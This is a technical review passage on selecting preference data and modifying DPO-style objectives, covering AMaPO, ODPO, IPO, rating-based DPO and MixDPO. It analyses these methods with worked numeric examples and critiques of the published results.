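A margin doesn't show whether either answer is good. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, therefore place each prompt on a map according to the average and the variance of its answers' scores:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (s_i-\mu)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $n$ is the number of answers. With two answers, the variance is the square of half the gap between their scores, so ranking pairs by variance gives the same order as ranking them by reward margin.

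The scores can come from an AI judge, a reward model, or each answer's similarity to one that GPT-4o wrote. None of these requires a human label, so developers could use the map to decide which answers to show to raters. Lee and colleagues put the cost of a human comparison at about $0.67 and a GPT-4o reference answer at half a cent.

They set aside the third of prompts with the highest variance and split the rest into halves with high and low averages. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on 19,579 UltraFeedback prompts, with regions based on similarity to GPT-4o's answers:

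| Training data | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, SimPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% | 47.5% | 33.1% |
| High variance | 8.6% | 4.2% | 43.1% | 30.0% |
| Low variance, low average | 11.6% | 5.2% | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| Low variance, high average | 17.7% | 25.2% | 48.1% | 50.9% |
| Everything | 18.2% | 17.5% | 49.4% | 47.5% |

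The high-average region was the best third in every column. Training on it beat training on the whole dataset with SimPO but did slightly worse with DPO. SimPO barely improved the model when the training data was a random third, so part of the high-average region's advantage may be that the model learns from it faster with these settings. Training longer on the random third would test that.

GPT-4o both wrote the reference answers and judged MT-Bench, which could favour this selection. But the high-average region still did best with SimPO when ArmoRM supplied the scores, so GPT-4o's dual role doesn't explain the whole result.

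The evidence is weaker for DPO. Lee and colleagues repeated one experiment with three random seeds, which they describe as SimPO training, although the averages match their DPO results. The high-average third scored 16.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 13.2% for a random third, but the two were nearly tied on MT-Bench and on Evol-Instruct, a set of prompts of varying complexity. With Mistral 7B and DPO, the low-average region did better on two of the three benchmarks.

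When Lee and colleagues increased the share of data used from 3.3% to 50%, results for the high-average region kept improving, so a third of the data is not a natural stopping point. About 6,500 prompts were enough to nearly match the AlpacaEval results of full DPO training.

They also tried Preference-Dissection, a set of 5,240 pairs with human labels. Training on any of the selections gave results close to the untrained model's. With DPO, the high-average third scored 5.0% on AlpacaEval and a random third 4.5%, but on MT-Bench the random third scored higher, 32.5% to 29.4%. The evidence for the map therefore comes mostly from GPT-4's labels.

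### Why the two rules disagree

Lee and colleagues favour small gaps between answers, while Huang and colleagues favour large reward-model margins. The source of the answers may explain the disagreement. In the datasets Huang and colleagues used, one capable model wrote all the answers to a prompt, so even the rejected one was probably decent. UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models of varying ability, so a large gap may just mean that one answer is terrible.

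It is still odd that the best region contains pairs with small gaps, since Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the labels on such pairs are often unreliable. The high-average region may work because its preferred answers are good, rather than because the labels identify the better answer in each pair. One could test this by training a model to imitate only the preferred answers, or by shuffling the labels. If the results stayed the same, the improvement would not show that the model had captured more of the raters' preferences.

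### Comparing scores with labels

Lee and colleagues also use the map to look for bad labels. For each prompt, they compare the answers' scores $s_i$ with the ratings $g_i$ in the dataset:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i s_i g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

They call this a correlation, but it is a cosine similarity, which doesn't subtract the averages first. It can therefore be high even when the ratings and scores rank the answers differently. If two answers have ratings of 5 and 4 and scores of 0.8 and 0.9, $S$ is 0.99 even though the order is reversed. With ratings of 5 and 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the order agrees but $S$ is only 0.92.

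If all the ratings are equal, the formula reduces to $\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$, which is close to 1 when the average is high and the variance is low. Lee and colleagues found that prompts with high $S$ lie mainly in the high-average region, and they suggest that the labels there are more reliable. However, the formula alone would produce much of this link between high $S$ and high averages.

The measure can still reveal real errors. For a prompt about who sings "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*, GPT-4 had rated the correct answer, LaVern Baker, at 2.75 and two wrong answers at 3.25 and 3.0. $S$ is 0.67 for this prompt, whereas an ordinary correlation is about −0.17, which signals the error much more clearly.

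Lee and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B separately on the 1% of prompts with the highest $S$ and the 1% with the lowest, about 200 prompts each. With DPO, the high-$S$ model beat the low-$S$ model on MT-Bench by 30.3% to 25.6%, but with SimPO the low-$S$ model was slightly ahead. These training sets are too small to show whether $S$ identifies reliable labels.

### A mixture from five datasets

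Djuhera and colleagues combined several filters on the five public datasets whose labels they had audited. They kept pairs whose prompts Llama 3.3 70B rated as good or excellent and harder than "very easy". The preferred answer also had to score higher than the rejected one on a reward model called FsfairX. From what remained, they kept pairs whose preferred answer scored above the 25th percentile for its dataset, or above the 80th for the code dataset, and removed duplicate prompts.

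This produced 170,000 pairs, but the resulting models were worse at coding and following instructions than models trained on TuluDPO, the best of the five sources. Djuhera and colleagues therefore relaxed the filters. They added 17,000 pairs, mainly to strengthen maths and code, and then 3,000 on reasoning and finding information, some with prompts of only average quality. The final mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, which supplied 81% of them. These are the average scores on 14 benchmarks after DPO:

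| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix also gave six other models their highest average benchmark scores, beating TuluDPO by 1.1 to 1.9 points. However, Djuhera and colleagues revised the recipe after seeing benchmark results and then reported results on the same benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks. The benchmarks cover areas such as knowledge, maths and code. The results are good evidence that filtering can improve a model's skills, but they don't show whether people prefer its answers.

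Djuhera and colleagues also argue that checking the order of two answers works better than keeping only large reward gaps, but the table for their main comparison probably contains a serious mistake. Large-gap filtering combined with their quality filter has exactly the same scores as the first version of UltraMix on all 14 benchmarks for both models, which would not happen if the models had been trained on different data.

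A separate test on HelpSteer3 supports the argument better. Keeping only pairs with reward gaps above the 60th percentile lowered the average score by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Removing only the pairs that the reward model ordered differently from the preference labels raised it by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. The first filter keeps 40% of the pairs and the second probably keeps more, so the amount of data may account for part of the difference.

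### What a filter removes

Keeping only the pairs whose label matches a reward model's ranking can remove a minority's preferences entirely. Suppose 100 raters each compare a direct answer with a cautious one, each for a different but similar question about painkillers, and 60 prefer the direct answer while 40 prefer the cautious one. If the reward model always scores the direct answer slightly higher, the filter drops all 40 pairs in which the rater preferred the cautious answer, and the remaining 60 all favour the direct one.

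With all 100 labels, a larger $\beta$ could have helped preserve the 60–40 split, but it can't bring back choices the filter has removed.

The reward model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 gave smaller margins to ties than to pairs that strongly divided raters, so dropping pairs with small margins would tend to remove ties first. Many disputed pairs would stay in the data, each with only one side's label.

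Selecting pairs by score can also replace the raters' preferences with the scoring model's. On Preference-Dissection, the scores that Lee and colleagues used agreed with only about 68% of the human choices. For the pairs where they disagreed, Lee and colleagues trained one model on the human choices and another on the order implied by the scores. The second did better on MT-Bench, by 31.9% to 28.1%, which they take as a sign that the scores are reliable. But the scores measured similarity to GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o also judged the MT-Bench results, so raters who disliked GPT-4o's style would look mistaken on both measures.

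FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so filtering other datasets with it can carry the preferences of GPT-4 and a small group of crowdworkers into those datasets.

None of these studies appears to have measured how selection affects minority raters. Huang and colleagues used labels from reward models, so they had no raters to compare. Lee and colleagues had human labels for one dataset but didn't divide the results by group. Djuhera and colleagues describe only one of their sources, HelpSteer, as having human ratings. It makes up 1.7% of UltraMix, and they built its pairs from average scores.

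PRISM links each rating to an anonymous rater, so researchers could use it to test directly whether a filter removes more of some groups' choices than others'. They could turn the ratings into pairs, apply the filter and count how many of each group's choices remain. If a group supplied 10% of the pairs and the filter kept half of them but 80% of everyone else's, the group's share would fall to 6.5%. The filter would probably remove the pairs in which the group's preferences differed most from the reward model's scores.

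## How do ranking and strength measurements change the training objective?

The DPO loss on a pair of answers depends only on how far training has moved their probabilities apart. It does not account for which answer the model currently makes more probable or how strongly anyone preferred one over the other. Most attempts to add this information change the margin in the loss, which is how far the preferred answer should lead before the training signal weakens. The methods differ mainly in how they set that margin, which can be a constant or depend on a rater's grade or the model's own mistakes.

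To compare them, let $g$ be the gain, the number of nats by which training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's. The gain equals the preference margin $\delta$ plus the reference model's initial error $c$. The implicit reward margin is $\beta g$, so the DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$.

### A constant target and a margin that grows

With one label per pair, this loss keeps falling however large the gain becomes. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, instead penalises the model for missing its fixed target in either direction:

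$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(g - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats. If raters disagree and every vote enters the data, the loss is lowest at $(2\alpha - 1)$ times the target, so the two methods end up in different places:

| Rater share | Ideal gain under DPO | Ideal gain under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1 nat |
| 90% | 22 nats | 4 nats |
| 100% | No limit | 5 nats |

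IPO therefore stops one vote from producing unlimited confidence, but it makes misranked pairs harder to correct. In the painkiller example, the reference model favours the cautious answer by 5 nats. DPO would reverse the ranking once 62% of raters preferred the direct answer, while IPO would only produce a tie even if every rater did. IPO also sets the same target for a spelling correction as for a medical one.

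Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset (ODPO) in 2024, in which the margin grows with preference strength:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta g - h)$$

Here $h$ is the offset, which can come from a rater's grade or from the difference between two scores. When Khorasani and colleagues reimplemented ODPO for HelpSteer3, they set $h$ to 0.75 for "slightly better", 1.5 for "better" and 2.25 for "much better". The offset keeps a pair's weight in the gradient higher for longer. If the reference model misranks a pair by 20 nats and $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the model finds the two answers equally likely. With the offset for "much better", the weight at that point is still 0.56.

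ODPO can also distinguish the two cases in which six raters preferred the direct answer and four the cautious one, but with different grades. If each vote is a separate pair in the training data, ODPO's loss is lowest at an implicit reward margin of 1.77 when the six feel strongly and the four don't, and at 0.27 when the four feel strongly and the six don't. DPO's loss would be lowest at 0.41 in both cases. ODPO still ranks the direct answer first in the second case, although the average grade favours the cautious one. ODPO needs the separate votes to distinguish the cases, whereas Khorasani and colleagues trained on a single combined grade for each pair, as most developers would.

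Unlike IPO's target, ODPO's offset is only a minimum for the margin between the two answers. If all ten raters find the direct answer slightly better, the ODPO loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, just as DPO's does.

### A margin set by the rest of the batch

A margin can also depend on how well the model already ranks the pair. *AMaPO* observes that DPO's reference model acts as a badly chosen margin. DPO initially pushes equally hard on a pair where the reference model favours the preferred answer by 20 nats and on one where it favours the rejected answer by 20 nats. The push on the first pair is mostly wasted, and the push on the second is weaker than it could be.

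The proposed method, adaptive margin-attached preference optimisation (AMaPO), builds on SimPO, which has no reference model and requires the same margin of every pair. AMaPO keeps SimPO's per-token score for a pair,

$$s = \beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)$$

where $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the model's average log-probabilities per token for the preferred and rejected answers. AMaPO then compares the pair with the others in its training batch. If $\mu$ is the batch's average score and $\mathrm{SD}$ its standard deviation, the margin $h$ is

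$$u = \max\!\Big(\frac{\mu - s}{\mathrm{SD}}\,\mu,\; 0\Big), \qquad h = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u = 0 \\ \beta e^{u} & \text{if } u > 0\end{cases}$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(s - h)$. Training treats $h$ as a constant within each step, so the model can't lower its loss by shrinking the margin.

Suppose $\beta = 3$, the batch average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. A misranked pair has a score of −1, so the rejected answer is ahead by a third of a nat per token. Then $u = \frac{1-(-1)}{2}\times 1 = 1$ and the margin is $h = 3e \approx 8.15$. Adding the margin raises the loss on the pair from 1.31 to 9.15 and its weight in the gradient from 0.73 to almost exactly 1.

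The weight can't go above 1, so the exponential has less effect than the formula suggests. When $u$ is positive, the margin is at least $\beta$, and a margin of only 3 would give this pair a weight of 0.98. In practice, the rule acts much like a switch, on for pairs below the batch average and off for those above it.

### Two cases where the rule misfires

*AMaPO* describes the method as giving correctly ranked pairs a margin of zero. The formula does this only for pairs at or above the average. The table applies it to several pairs, again with $\beta = 3$ and a standard deviation of 2:

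| Batch average | Pair's score | Margin | Weight without margin | Weight with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (misranked) | 8.15 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 (correct) | 3.85 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.5 (correct) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| −1 | −3 (misranked) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 1 (correct) | 8.15 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Training pushes nearly as hard on the pair with a score of 0.5 as on the misranked pair, even though the first is already in the right order. The method was meant to avoid this kind of training on correct pairs, although one could defend it as a way to get a larger margin between the two responses.

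The last two rows are harder to defend. When the batch average is negative, multiplying by $\mu$ reverses the sign of the comparison, so only pairs above the average get the margin. The badly misranked pair still has a high weight because its score is so low, but the correctly ranked pair now has a higher one.

*AMaPO* supports its use of the batch average with evidence about models that have already had preference training, whose scores tend to be positive. Early in training, the average could easily be near zero. With the default of 32 pairs per estimate and a true average of 0.2, chance alone would make the batch average negative more than a quarter of the time. The rule would then switch between favouring weak pairs and favouring strong ones. Replacing the second $\mu$ in the formula with its absolute value would prevent the reversal.

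### Better answers without a better ranking

These are the results for Llama 3 8B Base after training on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is for prompts and answer-writing models that also appeared in training, and the win rates are from AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Accuracy | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.7% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| SimPO | 78.1% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| AMaPO | 77.3% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

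Moving from DPO to SimPO improves both accuracy and win rate. AMaPO wins more often than SimPO but ranks slightly fewer pairs correctly, so better ranking of these pairs can't be the reason for its lead. Shorter answers explain part of the lead. AMaPO's answers were 11% shorter than SimPO's, and most of its 4.4-point advantage appears only after adjusting for length.

The accuracies on unfamiliar data do little to change this. On prompts outside the training data, AMaPO reached 91.4% and SimPO 91.1%. Both figures are higher than on familiar prompts because the researchers paired the best and worst of several answers, which makes the order easier to get right. AMaPO did have a clear advantage with Mistral 7B Base on answers from unfamiliar models, 83.6% to 76.1%.

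The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. With Llama 3 8B Base, every removal lowered the length-adjusted win rate. With the Instruct version, three of the four simplified methods beat the full method's 46.1%. The best, at 48.6%, no longer set the margin to zero for pairs above the average. It scored lower than the full method on MT-Bench (6.7 versus 7.2 out of 10), so the full method isn't worse on both measures. But its higher win rate casts some doubt on the claim that models improve because training leaves the easy pairs alone.

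Increasing the batch size from 16 pairs to 64 should make the margin more accurate, because the average is estimated from more pairs. It slightly improved ranking on the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where the better answer has the worse style, but lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 27.9% to 22.1%, about the same as SimPO's. The researchers suspect that pushing too hard on difficult pairs concentrates the model's probabilities too much, which would fit what Chen and colleagues saw when they weakened the reference model's influence. AMaPO also scored below SimPO on a maths benchmark for all four starting models, though usually by a fraction of a point.

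AMaPO's margin contains no information about people's preferences beyond the label. The method treats a low-scoring pair as one the model has yet to learn, but the pair may be mislabelled. Huang and colleagues' filter would discard many of the same pairs before training. FocalPO, another variant of DPO that *AMaPO* describes, reduces the weight of misranked pairs and concentrates on those the model already ranks correctly. Which approach is right depends on how many misranked pairs have correct labels, which varies between datasets.

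### Allowing for prompts that are hard to judge

Khorasani and colleagues use the raters' grades, but they also want training to allow for prompts on which judgments are noisy. They therefore combine a strength margin with a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt. There are two ways to do this. If $k$ is the grade, from 1 to 3, and $\tau$ sets how much margin each step is worth, the scores are

$$S_{\mathrm{AO}} = \frac{\beta g}{q(x)} - \tau k, \qquad S_{\mathrm{WR}} = \frac{\beta g - \tau k}{q(x)}$$

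and the loss is $-\log\sigma(S)$ in both cases. The "advantage-only" form (AO) divides only the reward gap by the scale. The "whole-residual" form (WR) subtracts the margin first and divides what remains.

With a reward gap of 2, a margin of 1 and a scale of 2, the AO score is $2/2 - 1 = 0$ and the WR score is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. Under AO, this gap is only just enough, because doubling the scale doubles the gap required for a given grade. Under WR, any gap above 1 is enough whatever the scale, but a larger scale makes the loss less sensitive to the gap. For a pair with a gap of −2 and a margin of 1, raising the scale from 1 to 2 reduces the size of the WR loss's gradient with respect to the gap from 0.95 to 0.41.

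The choice between AO and WR depends on what raters mean by "much better". AO is the natural form if they mean that the difference is large compared with their own uncertainty, while WR is the natural form if they mean a particular difference in quality, however unsure they are. The experiments don't show which is better. With Llama 3.2 1B, WR did slightly better on one set of test prompts and AO on the other.

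### How the scale is learned

Most prompts in HelpSteer3 have only one pair of answers, which is too little data to estimate a scale for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the scale from the text of the prompt. They divide the training prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups, with strength margins but no scale. Each auxiliary model then scores the pairs in the group left out of its training, so no pair gets a large reward gap just because a model memorised it.

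The researchers pool these scores and fit the network by minimising the WR loss while holding the auxiliary models' reward gaps fixed. The scale must lie between 0.5 and 2, and its geometric mean over the training prompts must be 1. They then freeze the network and train the final model, which is the only one users need.

The network can reduce the loss by raising the scale when a pair's reward gap falls short of its margin, and by lowering the scale when the gap exceeds the margin. For example, if the gap falls short by 1, the loss is 1.31 at a scale of 1 and 0.97 at a scale of 2. An earlier version learned the scale and the final model together without fixing the average scale. Because most gaps fell short, nearly every scale ended up close to the upper limit.

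Prompts on which the auxiliary models do badly therefore tend to get a larger scale, which makes WR train less strongly on their pairs. This treats poor performance as a sign of noise. AMaPO treats it as a sign that the model has more to learn, so it trains most strongly where the model does worst.

Answer length can also distort the scale, because reward gaps can vary more for prompts whose answers vary more in length. Khorasani and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the fitting gives such prompts a larger scale even if the gap per token is the same everywhere. Their main method therefore uses reward gaps per token, both to fit the scale and to train the final model.

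### What the scale adds

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on HelpSteer3. On two separate sets of prompts, a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 judged each method's answers against DPO's. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 judged them against stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length:

| Method | Wins over DPO, 400 prompts | Wins over DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
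| DPO | 50% | 50% | 16.4% |
| ODPO (margin of 0.75 per grade) | 55.5% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| Same loss with a margin of 1 per grade | 58.1% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| SimPO | 61.0% | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| WR | 59.4% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| WR per token, scale fixed at 1 | 62.0% | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| WR per token, learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The 65.3% is more trustworthy than the 68.0%, because Khorasani and colleagues used the 400 prompts to choose this version of the method. The last two rows differ only in the scale, so comparing them is the most informative. When the judge compared those two models directly on the 800 prompts, the model with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.0). Strength margins alone improved results much less, and on the larger set ODPO's advantage over DPO was small enough to be chance.

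The results in the table are uncertain because each method was trained only once, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. The method also uses far more computation than DPO, since its five auxiliary models needed 1,133 training updates in total, compared with 150 for each final model. A reward model is also an imperfect substitute for human judgment, although the AlpacaEval results, which use a different judge, point the same way.

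The scale probably doesn't measure human uncertainty. In a separate experiment, Khorasani and colleagues trained networks to predict how much HelpSteer3's raters had disagreed. On unseen prompts, the predictions barely correlated with the real disagreement (0.015 when the network saw only the prompt and 0.027 when it also saw the answers). Filtering had already removed the sharpest disagreements from HelpSteer3, which makes disagreement harder to predict. Yet a 1B model trained with a scale based on the weaker, prompt-only predictions still beat DPO 56.0% of the time on the 400 prompts and 54.4% on the 800, compared with 50.5% and 50.6% for strength margins without a scale. A scale can apparently help for reasons that have little to do with which prompts people disagree about.

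### Adding ratings to DPO

Some datasets contain a rating for each answer as well as the preference label. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* why ratings could make learning much faster. If the true reward gap is 10, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. Telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 12 by counting choices would therefore take a huge number of comparisons, and that number grows exponentially with the gap, whereas accurate ratings show the difference immediately.

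Their first method, rating DPO (RDPO), adds the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeats the derivation of DPO. If $d$ is the preferred answer's rating minus the rejected one's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta g - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,d\Big)$$

This has the same form as ODPO's loss, with the rating gap as the offset. The constant $\beta_1$ represents distrust of the ratings, so a smaller value gives them more weight.

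The derivation shows a side effect that is easy to miss in ODPO. The loss counts the same preference twice, because votes and accurate ratings both describe it. Suppose the raters split 6–4, the ratings correctly imply a gap of 0.4, and $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ are both 0.1. The ideal reward margin is then 0.8, as if $\beta$ had been halved. Adding accurate ratings therefore makes the minority's answer even rarer. If the two answers were equally likely under the reference model, DPO's ideal model would make the majority's answer 58 times as likely as the minority's, and RDPO's would make it about 3,300 times as likely.

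The other main method, ML-RDPO, avoids this by asking the reward margin to match the rating gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta g) + \frac{(d - \beta g)^2}{2V}$$

$V$ is the assumed variance of the ratings' errors. The loss now penalises a margin that is too large as much as one that is too small, as in IPO, but each pair has its own target. For a pair without a rating, the loss omits the second term. The researchers chose $V = 0.01$, which makes the second term dominate. For a rating gap of 2, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.001, so the label has little effect on pairs that have a rating.

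Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons and came second or third in the other three. Methods that used only labels or only ratings did less well. With Mistral 7B, ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the pairs had no rating.

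UltraFeedback is a favourable test of this because GPT-4's scores also determine which answer is labelled as preferred. This violates an assumption in the derivation of ML-RDPO, that the errors in a pair's label and its rating are independent. The experiments therefore test whether it helps to keep the size of a score difference as well as its sign. They don't test whether people's ratings would improve on their choices, and the painting experts' uneven use of a five-point scale suggests that human ratings would be noisier.

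The researchers imitated bad ratings by swapping the two answers' scores in up to 30% of the pairs. Performance dropped quickly with $\beta_1 = 1/40$ but barely changed with $\beta_1 = 1/10$. They also prove that with the right $\beta_1$, RDPO's guarantee is never worse than DPO's, however poor the ratings. This offers limited reassurance, because a very large $\beta_1$ turns RDPO back into DPO, and developers who don't know how accurate their ratings are will have to find the right value by trial and error.

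### Requiring the right order

Strength margins make misranked pairs easier to correct but do not guarantee that training will correct them. Yang and colleagues traced the remaining failures to an objective that RLHF and DPO share. If the reference model favoured the rejected answer strongly enough, that answer should still rank higher under this objective, so fixing these failures requires changing the objective.

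One change is to add a constraint to the RLHF objective that the preference margin must be at least zero. For the painkiller question, where raters favour the direct answer 6–4, the optimum without the constraint still puts the cautious answer 0.95 nats ahead. The constraint moves the optimum to an exact tie, the nearest point that satisfies it. If 70% of raters favour the direct answer, the constraint has no effect because that answer already leads by 3.47 nats.

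The second repair deletes the reference model's error from the DPO loss whenever that error is positive. With all ten votes in the data, this changes only the six pairs that prefer the direct answer, because the error is negative for the other four. The direct answer then ends up about 2.1 nats ahead, which makes it roughly 8 times as likely as the cautious one. If these were the only possible answers, the model would give the cautious answer half the time under the first repair and about 11% of the time under the second.

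A strict requirement is also risky when it applies to whole answers. In the HH-RLHF conversation about VPN services, the model would have to close a 458-nat gap between "You're welcome." and the long paragraph that the rater preferred. This would greatly distort the model to favour a text it will never write word for word. The requirement is also a problem when a dataset keeps separate votes, because only a tie satisfies raters on both sides.

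### Training on whole rankings

When one person ranks several answers, developers usually split the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Viano and colleagues note that DPO's derivation also works for whole rankings, using the Plackett-Luce model. This model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. For three answers with scores $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$,

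$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

With two answers, this ranking model is the Bradley-Terry model. Replacing each score with the implicit reward gives a loss for the whole ranking, because $Z(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO.

A loss on whole rankings can use information that pairs lack. In Town X, half the raters ranked the direct answer (A) first, the cautious one (B) second and the question about tablets (C) third, and the other half ranked them in reverse. Training on pairs gives all three answers the same score, but the Plackett-Luce model, fitted to the whole rankings, gives B a score about 0.35 higher than the others. At $\beta = 0.1$, with a reference model that finds the answers equally likely, the ideal model would produce B 94% of the time. In Town Y, where A is the only answer that nobody ranks last, it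 would produce A just as often.

This sensible-looking compromise follows from an assumption about how people rank things. If raters are instead assumed to pick out the worst answer first, then the worst of those left, fitting the same rankings from Town X gives B a score 0.35 lower than the others, and the ideal model would choose B only 1.5% of the time. A and C would each appear about 49% of the time, which nearly matches the town's first choices. Both versions use the same rankings, so a developer who trains on them has to decide, knowingly or not, whether the model should give everyone's second choice or divide its answers between the two favourites.

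## Can a training objective preserve differing preferences?

Raters can differ in how strongly they prefer an answer (strength), which answer they prefer (direction), and how many take each side (proportion). Ordinary DPO can lose all three. For the ten raters who split 6–4 over the painkiller answers, a method would preserve strength if it distinguished raters who cared a lot from those who hardly cared. It would preserve direction if it treated the four votes for caution as preferences rather than mistakes, and proportion if the trained model gave cautious advice about 40% of the time. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several objectives for "diverse" or "pluralistic" preferences, but most address only one of these differences.

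### Letting β vary

If $g$ is the gain in nats, DPO predicts that a rater prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\beta g)$, using the same β for every comparison. In MixDPO, which Imai and colleagues introduced in January 2026, β is a random quantity and the loss uses the average prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta g)\big]$$

Here $p(\beta)$ is a distribution over positive numbers, and training adjusts its parameters along with the model's. The idea comes from mixed logit, which economists use to represent differences in how sensitive people are to, say, the price of a train ticket. In MixDPO, comparisons differ in how sharply the rater distinguishes a better answer from a worse one.

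Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and the gain is 20 nats. These values of β give predictions of 0.60 and 0.97, which average 0.79. DPO with β fixed at the mean, 0.1, predicts 0.88. The table compares the two approaches at other gains. "Push" means the size of the loss's gradient with respect to $g$.

| Gain (nats) | Prediction, β = 0.1 | Prediction, mixed β | Push, β = 0.1 | Push, mixed β |
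|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.088 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 60 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 |

At a gain of −20, the model has moved against the label. A comparison with β = 0.02 would produce that label 40% of the time and one with β = 0.18 only 3% of the time, so the loss treats the label as coming from a weak preference and updates the model a quarter as strongly as DPO does. Imai and colleagues describe this as automatically reducing the influence of weak or ambiguous preferences. But the only evidence that the preference is weak is the model's disagreement with the label. If the model leans towards direct advice, a strong preference for caution has the same small effect on it as a careless vote for caution.

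Because β is always positive, $\sigma(\beta g)$ is above one half for every rater or for none. Raters can differ in how reliably they pick the better answer, with those whose β is near zero choosing almost at random, but they must all agree on which answer is better. As in the Bradley-Terry model, majority preferences can't form cycles. The general mixed logit model in economics doesn't have these limits, because its coefficients can be negative and each attribute can have its own. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their version covers disagreement about how much quality matters, but not about what quality is.

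MixDPO doesn't preserve proportion either. At the same average β, a spread of β values amplifies the majority more than a single value does. With all ten painkiller votes in the data, the ideal gain is 4.2 nats under the mixed β above, compared with 4.1 under DPO. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the cautious one would appear 1.5% of the time under MixDPO and 1.7% under DPO. For a 9–1 split, the ideal gain rises from 22 nats under DPO to 69 under MixDPO.

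### MixDPO's results

Imai and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B on PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They tried two distributions for β, LogNormal and Gamma, which took about 2% and 10% longer to train than DPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 425 test prompts with those of the same model before preference training:

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, LogNormal | MixDPO, Gamma |
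|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Five of the twelve differences between MixDPO and DPO are statistically significant. Three are gains, all with Pythia. Both versions of MixDPO beat DPO on PRISM, and the Gamma version also did so on Community Alignment, though it still lost to the model it was trained from more often than it won. The other two significant differences are the Gamma version's losses of 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. At least for that version, these losses contradict the claim that MixDPO improves results for subgroups without lowering average performance.

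The HH-RLHF results also count against the explanation that MixDPO reduces to DPO when raters agree because its distribution over β narrows. The Gamma distribution did narrow on HH-RLHF, but performance still got much worse. The average β also fell, which might be the reason, since a lower β lets the trained model move further from the reference model.

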